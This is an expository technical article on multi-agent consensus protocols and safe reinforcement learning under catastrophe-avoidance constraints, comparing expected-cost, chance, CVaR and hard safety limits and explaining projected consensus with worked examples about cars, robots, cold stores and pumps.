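# Multi-agent consensus under catastrophe-avoidance constraints: consensus protocols and safe multi-agent reinforcement learning

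## Agents, agreement and states that cannot be undone

Multi-agent consensus under catastrophe-avoidance constraints is the problem of getting a group of agents to agree on one value, plan or action while avoiding outcomes that nobody can reverse. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a car, a warehouse robot, a server or a program built on a language model. The subject draws on distributed computing, control theory and machine learning, which sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

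Suppose two self-driving cars approach an unmarked junction at right angles. Either could cross alone safely, but if both cross at once they collide, and no later manoeuvre can undo the collision. The danger depends on the joint action, the combination of the actions that all agents take at one moment. The unsafe set is the set of states that the system as a whole must not enter, and a catastrophe is entry into an unsafe state from which no later action can recover. If a car stops with its nose over the line, the system may be in an unsafe state, but the car can still reverse out, so this is not a catastrophe.

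Agreement between the cars, the safety of what they agree on, and their safety while they are agreeing are separate properties. If each car's software gives its own car priority, the cars disagree and crash, but if each gives priority to the other car, they still disagree and both wait without harm. *A-DRIVE* (2022), a proposal for connected automated vehicles, starts from this second case: cars reach a junction at nearly the same time under a first-come, first-served rule, and each ranks itself lower, which can leave them all waiting.

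Agreement does not guarantee safety. Two cars can agree that the eastbound car crosses first and the northbound car half a second later, and still collide because half a second is too short. A good plan can also arrive too late. A car travelling at 10 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres a second every second, needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 15 metres from the junction when the cars start exchanging messages, and the exchange takes one second, it has only 5 metres left when it is told to wait. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop before entering the junction.

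### Two meanings of consensus

Consensus is the state in which all correctly working agents hold the same value or decision. A consensus protocol is the rule they follow to reach it. Researchers in distributed computing and control theory have long studied such protocols, but the two fields model the process quite differently.

In distributed computing the agents are processes, programs that run on separate machines and exchange messages. The textbook case is a database spread over several machines. When a transaction ends, the machines involved must all record it or all discard it, because a bank transfer that one machine records and another discards leaves the accounts inconsistent. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson reduce the problem to one bit in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). Each process starts with 0 or 1, exchanges messages with the others, and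 decides by writing 0 or 1 into a write-once output register, so no later message can change its decision.

The usual definition makes three demands. Agreement means that no two correctly working processes decide differently. Validity means that the agreed value is an acceptable one, for example one that a correctly working process proposed. Termination means that every correctly working process eventually decides. (The words "correctly working" are there because some processes may crash, or may be Byzantine agents, which can behave arbitrarily and send contradictory messages.)

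A validity condition rules out trivial protocols, such as one that always outputs 0, which reaches agreement and terminates at once whatever the inputs. Fischer and colleagues use a weak condition, requiring only that both 0 and 1 be possible outcomes, while other definitions tie the output more closely to the inputs. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) uses "valid consensus" to mean that all honest agents hold the same value at the end, which is agreement without any validity condition.

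None of the three requirements concerns the world outside the network. If both cars propose "both go", deciding "both go" satisfies agreement, validity and termination. Validity rules out dangerous values only if someone has defined "acceptable" to exclude them.

In control theory the agents are more often vehicles or sensors, and they reach agreement by repeatedly nudging their numbers towards one another. A communication graph records who can hear whom: each agent is a node, and an edge between two nodes means that information passes between those agents. The idea has roots in statistics. Morris DeGroot published a model of group opinion in 1974 in which, as Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, sets it out, each person in each period replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' opinions, and the weights never change. Olfati-Saber and Murray treated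 networks of machines in the same spirit in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004), where links may come and go and messages may arrive late. In its simplest form the rule, as Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2006), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, write it, is

$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + \varepsilon \sum_{j \in N_i} \bigl(x_j(k) - x_i(k)\bigr).$$

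Here $x_i(k)$ is agent $i$'s value after $k$ rounds, $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive step size. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse proposed a closely related rule that is easier to compute by hand, in which each agent takes the unweighted mean of its own value and its neighbours' values.

Take three robots on a straight track, at the 0, 30 and 60 metre marks, that have to meet at one point. The middle robot hears both others; the outer two hear only the middle one. After one round their positions are

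$$\frac{0+30}{2}=15, \qquad \frac{0+30+60}{3}=30, \qquad \frac{30+60}{2}=45.$$

The distance between the outer robots has dropped from 60 metres to 30. A second round moves the robots to 22.5, 30 and 37.5 metres, which halves the distance again. After ten rounds it is about six centimetres, but it never reaches zero. Consensus in this tradition means that the values converge, so an engineer has to specify how close is close enough. Unlike with a write-once register, there is no moment at which the group has decided.

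The meeting point also need not be the mean of the starting points. If the robot at 0 had been the one that hears both others, the three would have ended up near 25.7, because this rule gives more weight to agents with more neighbours. When the final value matters, control theorists add a requirement, for instance that it equal the mean of the starting values. This requirement serves roughly the same purpose as validity in distributed computing. Olfati-Saber and colleagues call consensus with such a requirement "constrained consensus", although the constraint is unrelated to danger.

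If there is a pit at the 20 metre mark, the first robot drives into it while moving from 15 after one round to 22.5 after two, even though all three starting points and the meeting point at 30 are safe. A database process does not run this risk in the same way, because its provisional value is only stored in memory and has no effect until the process acts on a decision. In control theory, the value is often the agent's actual position or speed, so the agent physically passes through every intermediate step. Nedić, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Constrained Consensus and Optimization in Multi-Agent Networks*, observed that most earlier work on consensus algorithms had left the agents' values unconstrained. The averaging rule above has no term that could represent a pit.

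### Safety and liveness

Safety means that nothing forbidden ever happens, and liveness means that the required result is eventually reached. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both precisely in *Defining Liveness*, treating a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the violation. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

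"The two cars are never in the junction together" is a safety property. "Each car eventually gets across" is a liveness property, because it may still come true even after an hour of waiting. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. If the requirement is "each car gets across within a minute" and a car has not crossed when the minute is up, nothing that happens later can undo the failure.

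For Alpern and Schneider, a violation is beyond repair in the sense that later events cannot remove it from the record of the run. If two cars are in a junction at the same time and narrowly miss each other, they have permanently broken the rule against sharing it, even though neither is damaged. In a catastrophe, the physical situation is beyond repair as well. A rule that forbids the unsafe set therefore covers every catastrophe in that set, along with many violations that the group could survive.

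Agreement and validity, in their usual forms, are safety properties, while termination is a liveness property. A group whose members never decide therefore violates neither agreement nor validity. Similarly, two cars that wait for each other forever obey every rule against collisions. *Rules of the Road* (2020), a study of traffic rules for autonomous vehicles, describes this problem, called deadlock, on a grid of streets, where cars form a closed loop and each waits for something that another car in the loop holds.

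Waiting is itself a joint action, so a group that never decides is safe only if waiting is harmless from its current state. On an empty road, waiting only causes delay. Two aircraft that circle an airport while their computers settle which lands first are burning fuel, and if they take too long to agree, both enter the unsafe set. A car that gives way while standing on a railway line can also enter the unsafe set by waiting.

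Many theoretical models assume that an agent can safely abstain, which means returning no decision or a default action when agreement is insufficient. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a single agent that may decline to act, and gives abstaining a reward of zero in every situation. That is a reasonable model of a robot that can switch itself off on a factory floor, but a poor one of an aircraft in flight.

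### Markov games and reinforcement learning

A basic consensus protocol settles one question, but cars on the road face a series of questions, and each answer changes the situation in which the next one arises. The standard model for this is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, in which several agents act in a shared, changing state. The state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of every car. At each step all agents act, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agents' joint action, not on earlier events, which is what "Markov" means. Each agent also receives a reward, a number that scores the step for that agent.

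A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In symbols, $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ when it observes $o_i$. The observation usually covers much less than the full state. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a car in traffic, which sees only the cars near it. Together, the agents' policies form a joint policy. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the whole team shares one safety rule, and a joint policy counts as safe only if every run it could produce obeys that rule.

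Reinforcement learning methods look for good policies by trial and error. The agent acts and receives rewards, and a training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. With several agents, the most common arrangement is centralised training with distributed execution (usually called "decentralised" in the literature). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's actions during training, typically through a critic, which is a learned estimate of how well things are going. After deployment the critic is not used, and each agent has only its own observations and whatever messages the system permits. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) contrasts this with full central control, which requires something like fast, free and perfect communication, and with methods that use no central information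 even in training.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the centralised training phase normally takes place in a simulator. During training, a critic that sees both cars can mark an approach as dangerous even when a hedge hides one car from the other. The deployed car lacks the critic's view, which makes it unsafe unless it has learned to slow down for hedges.

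### Learning when a mistake is final

An agent that learns by trial and error learns about mistakes by making them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that reinforcement learning theory typically makes this workable by assuming either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent gets a fresh start at the beginning of every episode. A real crash breaks both assumptions. Liaw and Plaut blame a familiar principle of the field, optimism under uncertainty, by which an agent tries a little-known action because later gains can make up for an early loss. This reasoning fails for a self-driving car because no later gains can make up for a fatal crash.

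Learning theory usually measures regret, the shortfall against some reference policy, and counts a method as successful when the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. This measure can hide catastrophes, because one crash in a million crossings barely changes the average. Plaut and colleagues instead track the probability that no catastrophe has happened at all, which is the product of the chances of avoiding one at each step. A car with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each crossing has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand.

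Designers can let the agents crash in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. Plaut and colleagues accept that this works as long as the assumptions hold in the laboratory, but they argue that sufficiently general agents will meet situations in the world that the laboratory did not contain. They do not measure this. Their argument is strong for cars on public roads but weak for robots in a fenced warehouse with a fixed floor plan.

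Adding agents makes the gap between simulator and world harder to close. With five possible actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have nearly ten million, so training may never sample the few fatal combinations. Each of the two cars at the junction could have crossed it alone ten thousand times without incident and still have learned nothing about crossing it at the same time as the other.

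## What a safety constraint forbids: average cost, probability and hard limits

Training the two cars at the junction to be safe requires a formula for "safe", and the formulas in use forbid different things. To compare them, suppose that a run lasts 1,000 steps, during which the cars meet at the junction repeatedly, and that a collision wrecks both cars for the rest of the run. The collision costs 1 at the step when it happens, and everything else costs 0.

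### Limits on expected cost

One of the most popular formulations, according to Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is the expected-cost constraint, a limit on the average total cost of violations:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the joint policy, $s_t$ the state and $a_t$ the joint action at step $t$, $c$ the cost, and $d$ the limit. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and any value below 1 makes later costs count for less.

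With $\gamma = 1$ and $d = 0.01$, the constraint allows the cars to collide in up to one run in 100. Since they can collide only once per run, the average cost equals the probability of a collision. The two can differ when damage can recur. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and moving right ends both. If the average damage may not exceed $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. When $c = 5$, this probability is 5/6, and about 16 per cent of episodes end with ten or more units of damage. If damage must never exceed 5 units in any episode, the best policy does exactly 5 units every time.

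Discounting is a more serious problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066, of a collision at the start. A joint policy that is certain to crash the cars at step 500 therefore has an expected cost of about 0.0066 and satisfies the limit of 0.01. Any policy that delays an inevitable collision until step 459 or later also satisfies the limit.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* that, when the unsafe state is permanent, the discounted limit caps a weighted average of the probabilities of having failed within one step, two steps, three steps and so on, with less weight on the longer stretches. For an imagined run that has a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each step, and so lasts about 100 steps on average, the limit of 0.01 applies to the probability that the cars collide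 before the run stops. The limit is therefore useful for a journey of 100 steps but nearly worthless for one of 1,000.

### Limits on probability

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that the system enters the unsafe set $U$ at any point in the run:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\bigl(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le T\bigr) \le \delta.$$

There is no discount factor, so the policy with the certain crash at step 500 fails. Wachi and colleagues connect this constraint to expected cost through Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one violation is never more than the average number of steps in violation:

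$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\bigl(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t\bigr) \le \sum_{t} \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t \in U) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\text{number of steps in } U\bigr].$$

An undiscounted limit of $\delta$ on the average number of unsafe steps thus implies the chance constraint, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose that in one run in 1,000 a car stops with its front over the line for 20 steps. The probability of a violation is 0.001, but the average number of unsafe steps is 0.02. With $\delta = 0.01$, the policy satisfies the chance constraint but exceeds the limit on the average.

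It also matters whether the limit applies to each agent or to the group. If ten agents fail independently, each in 1 per cent of runs, at least one fails in about 9.6 per cent of runs ($1 - 0.99^{10}$). If the failures are not independent, the figure can be anywhere from 1 per cent, if all the agents fail in the same runs, to 10 per cent, if no two fail in the same run. Limiting each agent to 0.1 per cent keeps the group within 1 per cent whether or not the failures are independent.

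*Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (2026) requires the share of agents in the unsafe region to stay within a chosen fraction with high probability at each step. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the single-agent version of a Markov game.) With 100 agents and a fraction of 0.05, the constraint allows five agents to be in the unsafe region at every step, which may be tolerable if the region is a crowded aisle but not if it is a pit. Because the limit applies to each step separately, the probability of exceeding the fraction at some point in the run can be far higher than at any single step if agents can leave the region.

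A probability limit on a discounted total can permit a late catastrophe, just as a limit on a discounted average can. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires a run's total discounted cost to stay within a budget with high probability. With a budget of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a run in which the cars collide at step 500 is within budget.

Any limit above zero also lets an optimiser accept some failures to reduce cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a one-step problem. One action costs nothing and always ends in an unsafe state, while the other costs 1 and ends safely half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25 per cent, the policy with the lowest average cost picks each action with equal probability, and so chooses certain failure in half of all runs. Always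 taking the second action would raise the probability of safety to 50 per cent, and the runs that end safely cost 1 under either policy.

Schmid and colleagues propose counting only the costs of safe runs, because the battery use of a quadcopter that crashes doesn't matter. They tested this on a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. The standard policy sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy. The changed objective cut the average cost of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7. At the junction, wrecked cars burn no more fuel, so the policy that uses the least fuel under a 1 per cent limit on crashes may well crash as often as the limit allows.

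### Limits on the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst cases. At level $\beta = 0.99$ it is the average over the worst 1 per cent. For a random cost $Z$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \min_{\alpha}\Bigl\{\alpha + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(Z-\alpha,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The minimum occurs at the value at risk, the smallest level that $Z$ stays within with probability $\beta$.

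If the cars collide in 1 per cent of runs, the worst 1 per cent of runs are the collisions, and the CVaR at level 0.99 is 1. At level 0.9, collisions make up a tenth of the worst runs, so the CVaR is 0.1. When a run has only two possible costs, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a limit on the probability of collision. The CVaR adds information when accidents differ in severity. A collision of cost 1 in one run out of 100 and a collision of cost 10 in one run out of 1,000 both give an expected cost of 0.01, but the CVaR at level 0.999 is 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second.

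### What discounted limits imply for several agents

Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that have separate rewards but share a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, such as a voltage limit in a power network that serves several buildings. The usual training method subtracts a penalty from each agent's reward, namely $C$ times a multiplier, the price put on violating the constraint. Where this procedure settles, it enforces

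$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}[C(s)] \le 0, \qquad \mu(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t p_t(s),$$

where $p_t(s)$ is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of state $s$ at step $t$. The distribution $\mu$, called the occupation measure, describes how the system spends its time, with more weight on early steps. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the first 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the weight.

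An average of $C$ is a weak form of safety because slack at one moment can cancel a violation at another. If $C$ is 1 during a violation and $-0.1$ otherwise, the system may spend one-eleventh of its weighted time in violation. Tabas and colleagues get a probability limit with a small change to the penalty. They replace $C$ with an indicator, which is 1 when $C(s) \ge \alpha$ and 0 otherwise, minus the tolerated probability $\delta$. The average of an indicator is a probability, so the same training method now enforces

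$$\mathbb{P}_{s\sim\mu}\bigl(C(s)\ge\alpha\bigr) \le \delta.$$

Replacing $C$ with $\max(C-\alpha, 0) - \delta$ limits severity instead, giving $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta \le \alpha + \delta/(1-\beta)$. The formula for CVaR is a minimum over $\alpha$, so any particular $\alpha$ gives an upper bound.

They also suggest a single test for several constraints, but it needs a correction. As defined, the test is positive only when the system violates all of them at once. To limit the probability of violating any of them, it would have to be positive whenever the system violates at least one.

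These guarantees apply to a state drawn from $\mu$, whereas a catastrophe is a property of a whole run. If the cars are certain to collide at step 500 and stay wrecked, the wrecked states have a total weight of 0.0066, so the policy satisfies a limit of 0.01. If the model removes the wreck after one step, even a certain collision at the start has a weight of only $1-\gamma = 0.01$, so that policy also satisfies the limit. Tabas and colleagues accurately call their guarantees "near-term".

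A guarantee for the whole run is available at a price. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for a single agent, but their proof uses only the probabilities of runs, so it carries over to a joint policy. Suppose that the discounted average number of unsafe steps is at most $\frac{\delta}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t$. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{no violation up to step } T) \ge 1-\delta\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{-t}.$$

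The proof combines Boole's inequality with the fact that every step up to $T$ has a discount weight of at least $\gamma^T$. Without discounting, $\kappa$ is 1 and the limit holds as stated, which Paternain and colleagues had already proved in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019). With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 100$, $\kappa$ is about 1.7, so a nominal limit of 1 per cent becomes 1.7 per cent. With $T = 1{,}000$, $\kappa$ is about 2,300, which puts the bound above 100 per cent, so it no longer limits the probability. Dividing the cost limit by $\kappa$ restores the guarantee, but a limit 2,300 times tighter also rules out many policies that are safe enough.

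### Hard limits and chances of survival

A zero-violation constraint requires that no unsafe state occur at any step. With a function $h$ that is non-negative in permitted states and negative elsewhere, it reads

$$h(s_t) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0,$$

and if the system is random, this must hold with probability 1. The cars may not collide in any run, early or late. For several agents, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, give each agent its own such condition on what it observes, and the group is safe only if all of them hold.

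Mathematically, this is the expected-cost constraint with $d = 0$, because nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are all zero, whatever the discount factor. The equivalence is of little help in training because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, every violation raises the multiplier and nothing lowers it, so the penalties grow until training becomes unstable.

Plaut and colleagues set no limit at all and maximise their product of survival chances. With $q_t$ for the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before, the objective is

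$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t.$$

The steps need not be independent, because each factor is conditional on survival so far. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per step gives a 63 per cent risk over 1,000 steps. Reducing the total to 1 per cent would require a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

A shrinking average risk is not enough. Suppose that the risk at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$. Over 1,000 steps it averages 0.65 per cent, and the average tends to zero as the run gets longer. But the chance of survival is

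$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{1000}{1001} = \frac{1}{1001}.$$

For this reason, the theorem that Plaut and colleagues prove for an agent with a mentor compares the two total chances of survival rather than the averages. However, the product has no term for progress on the task, so two cars that never move get the maximum score of 1 where waiting is harmless.

### Permitted states that are already lost

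A system can satisfy $h(s_t) \ge 0$ now and have no way to keep satisfying it. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2024) gives the example of a car that approaches a fixed obstacle and can brake at no more than 10 m/s². The only constraint is that the distance to the obstacle must not fall below zero. At speed $v$ the car needs $v^2/20$ metres to stop, which is 20 metres at 20 m/s. If it is travelling at that speed 15 metres from the obstacle, it still satisfies the constraint, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle one second later at 10 m/s.

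Looking a few steps ahead may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues tested a controller that replanned at every step and braked as gently as its constraint allowed. When it checked for collisions only a short way ahead, it crashed from some states where full braking from the start would have prevented the crash.

The group therefore has to stay in a smaller region, a control-invariant set. This is a set $S$ of safe states from which some joint action always keeps the system inside the set:

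$$\text{for every } s \in S:\quad h(s)\ge 0 \ \text{ and there is a joint action } a \text{ with } f(s,a)\in S,$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state. For the braking car, the largest such set consists of the states in which the distance is at least $v^2/20$. Yang and colleagues prove that the corresponding region in their theory contains exactly the states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint for ever. A problem is feasible from those states and from no others.

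Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, treat the case of several agents. For a given joint policy they define a safety value as the lowest discounted value of $h$ along the whole run that follows. It obeys the recursion

$$V(s) = \gamma\,\min\{h(s),\, V(s')\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state under that policy. If $V(s)$ is non-negative, the run never violates the constraint. Discounting is harmless here in principle, because multiplying by a positive number does not change a sign. With $\gamma = 0.99$, though, a violation 500 steps ahead shrinks to under 1 per cent of its size, and a small error in a learned estimate could hide it.

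Computing the largest control-invariant set exactly usually means dividing the state space into a grid. With 100 values for each car's position and 100 for its speed, two cars have 100 million joint states and ten cars have $10^{40}$. Li and Azizan instead have the agents improve their policies one at a time. They prove that this converges to a joint policy that no agent can make safer by changing only its own part. Two agents changing together might still enlarge the safe set.

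Being inside a control-invariant set also does not determine which joint action the agents take. Suppose two cars meet head-on on a narrow road, too close to stop. They pass each other if both steer to their own left or both to their own right, but collide if one steers left and the other right. Safe joint actions exist in this state, but the cars avoid a collision only if they agree on one.

### The case for limiting expected cost

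The main argument for expected-cost constraints is that expected costs add up. If $V_r$ is the expected discounted reward of a policy, $V_c$ its expected discounted cost and $\lambda$ the multiplier, then

$$V_{r-\lambda c} = V_r - \lambda V_c,$$

so an algorithm that already maximises rewards can handle the constraint by treating the cost as a negative reward. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason for the formulation's popularity, and add that stricter constraints usually lower the reward. Paternain and colleagues turned probability limits into average costs for a similar reason. An agent that knows its world only from experience can estimate the probability of a safe run, but they saw no straightforward way to improve a policy with respect to it.

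That argument is now weaker because Mestres and colleagues derive a gradient for the probability itself, which gives the direction in which to change the policy to make safe runs more likely. However, they report that a discounted cost worked better in their own experiments, so there is still some practical reason to use one.

Sometimes the only feasible limit is above zero. If a car's brakes have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing at each step, no joint policy that keeps traffic moving can reduce the probability of a collision to zero. Tabas and colleagues say that satisfying a constraint at all times in a random system is "too difficult and in some cases too conservative".

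Li and Azizan object that any single violation could be catastrophic, and Zhang and colleagues say that real robots always require zero violations. Both teams use deterministic models, in which the joint action determines the next state. A hard limit in such a model rules out the collisions the model can predict, but it does not account for brake failures.

The objection is stronger against discounting than against averages when a catastrophe can happen only once. If a collision has a cost of 1, its undiscounted expected cost equals its probability, and a designer can set the limit at one in a million. A designer who needs discounting in training can still judge the finished policy by its probability of a collision over a full run. Ruling out a probability above one in a million with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million runs without a collision.

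## Reaching agreement when each agent has its own safe region

Suppose two cold stores share one cooling unit and have to agree on a temperature. The goods in store 1 spoil outside 0 to 4 degrees, those in store 2 spoil outside 3 to 10, and each store's controller knows only its own range. If the controllers start by proposing 0 and 10 degrees, plain averaging gives 5, which spoils the goods in store 1.

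Nedić and colleagues proposed a rule for such problems, the projected consensus algorithm. In each round an agent averages its own value with the values it has received, then moves to the nearest point of its own safe set:

$$x_i(k+1) = P_{X_i}\Bigl[\sum_{j} a_{ij}(k)\, x_j(k)\Bigr].$$

Here $X_i$ is agent $i$'s safe set, and $a_{ij}(k)$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s value in round $k$. This weight is zero if agent $i$ receives nothing from agent $j$ in that round. The projection $P_{X_i}$ returns the point of $X_i$ nearest to the average.

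With equal weights, the first average is 5. Controller 1 moves to 4, the nearest point in its range, and controller 2 can stay at 5. The next average is 4.5, so the pair moves to (4, 4.5), then to (4, 4.25). Both settings converge to 4 degrees, which is within the safe range for both stores.

Each controller's value satisfies its own constraint in every round. However, controller 2's value stays above 4, which violates store 1's constraint. Safety for all agents holds only in the limit, but the cooling unit has to act after finitely many rounds. If it uses controller 2's value, it will run slightly too warm. A safety margin solves the problem. If controller 1 uses the range 0 to 3.9, both values tend to 3.9, and from the fifth round on they satisfy both original constraints. The margin has to be small enough that the ranges still overlap.

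### The convergence theorem

The theorem of Nedić and colleagues requires every safe set to be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. All the sets must have at least one point in common. The weights must be doubly stochastic, meaning that the weights each agent uses add up to 1, and so do the weights that all agents together give to any one agent's value. Each agent must give at least some fixed minimum weight to its own value and to every other value it uses. Links between agents may come and go, but the links that keep recurring must connect every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries, and each must recur within some fixed number of rounds.

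Under these premises, all the agents' values converge to a single point that lies in every safe set. The theorem does not specify this point, which depends on the starting values, the weights and the order in which links appear.

The proof follows the distance to any common safe point $x$. Write $w_i(k)$ for agent $i$'s average before projection and $e_i(k) = x_i(k+1) - w_i(k)$ for the projection error, the correction that the projection makes. Projecting onto a convex set that contains $x$ brings a value closer to $x$:

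$$\|w_i(k)-x\|^2 \ge \|x_i(k+1)-x\|^2 + \|e_i(k)\|^2.$$

Averaging with doubly stochastic weights cannot increase the agents' total squared distance to $x$. Adding up the inequality over all agents and rounds therefore gives

$$\sum_{k}\sum_i \|e_i(k)\|^2 \le \sum_i \|x_i(0)-x\|^2.$$

The squared errors have a finite sum, so the errors tend to zero. The rule then behaves more and more like plain averaging, which removes disagreement. Since each agent's value stays in that agent's closed set, the common limit lies in every agent's set. In the cold-store example, the errors are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Their squares add up to 4/3, far below the bound of 52 obtained from the common point 4.

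The premise that the weights are doubly stochastic is unnecessary. The three robots on the track used weights that were not, because the middle robot's value carried a total weight of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 4/3. Proskurnikov and Cao (2017), in *Modulus consensus in discrete-time signed networks and properties of special recurrent inequalities*, outline a proof that also works for such weights. Each agent's distance to a fixed common point is at most the weighted average of the previous distances of itself and the agents it hears from. They prove that numbers that obey such an inequality and are bounded below all converge to the same value when the network is repeatedly connected. Distances cannot be negative, so they converge, which forces the projection errors to go to zero. Each agent can therefore choose its weights without coordinating with the others.

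### How fast the values converge

For a rate, Nedić and colleagues need stronger premises. Every agent must hear every other in every round and give all values equal weight, and the safe sets must share not just a point but a whole ball, with some centre $\bar x$ and radius $\delta$. Then, with $\tilde x$ for the limit,

$$\sum_i \|x_i(k)-\tilde x\|^2 \le \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{4R^2}\Bigr)^{k} \sum_i \|x_i(0)-\tilde x\|^2, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_i \|x_i(0)-\bar x\|.$$

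The bound shrinks by the same factor in every round, so convergence is geometric, but it can be much faster than the bound guarantees. The cold stores share the range from 3 to 4, so $\bar x = 3.5$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $R = 20$. With these values, the bound guarantees only that the total squared distance halves about every 1,100 rounds. The actual total squared distance falls to a quarter of its previous value in each round after the first.

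Without a shared ball, convergence can be slow. For example, two discs of radius 1 with centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1) touch at only one point. If the agents start at (1, 1) and (1, −1), each agent's horizontal distance from that point after $k$ rounds is exactly $1/\sqrt{k+1}$. Reducing the distance to 0.1 takes 99 rounds, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 9,999.

### When a premise fails

If store 1 needs 0 to 3 degrees and store 2 needs 5 to 10, no temperature suits both. Starting from 0 and 10, the controllers move to 3 and 5 in the first round. Their average is then 4, and the projections return them to 3 and 5 in every later round. Each controller satisfies its own constraint, but they never agree on a temperature for the cooling unit. A compromise of 4 degrees minimises the total squared distance to the two ranges but spoils the goods in both stores. Nedić and colleagues warn that in other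 cases without a common point, the values may oscillate or grow without bound.

It may also be hard for the agents to detect that their safe regions have no common point. After 100 rounds, the agents in the touching discs are still about 0.01 apart. If a gap of 0.01 separated the discs, the agents would always stay at least that far apart.

*Interval Consensus for Multiagent Networks* (2018) studies a different protocol for agents that each insist on a range of values. This protocol also needs the ranges to overlap for the agents to agree. When they do not overlap, the paper conjectures that the agents always settle into a single stable pattern. In an example with ten agents in a ring, they settled at values between the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit. For the stores with no common temperature, those values would be between 3 and 5 degrees.

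Convexity matters even if all agents have the same safe set. Suppose two pumps on one frame must run at the same speed, and the frame shakes itself apart between 20 and 30 revolutions per second. Proposals of 18 and 32 are both safe, but their average, 25, is not. Projection moves each pump's value to the nearest safe speed, but 20 and 30 are equally near. If one controller chooses 20 and the other chooses 30, the next average is 25 again.

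The same problem can occur without ties. Suppose each controller gives weight 3/4 to its own value and 1/4 to the other's. The averages are 21.5 and 28.5, which project to 20 and 30. The next averages, 22.5 and 27.5, project to 20 and 30 again, so the controllers never agree, even though they have the same set of safe speeds.

A protocol that picks one of the proposals would work better for the pumps, since 18 and 32 are both safe. The pumps could also agree on a side of the gap first, then average only the values on that side. Picking a proposal would not help the cold stores, because 0 degrees is too cold for store 2 and 10 is too warm for store 1. *On the Perturbed Projection-Based Distributed Gradient-Descent Algorithm* (2025), which projects onto private safe sets, lists non-convex sets and sets with no common point as future work.

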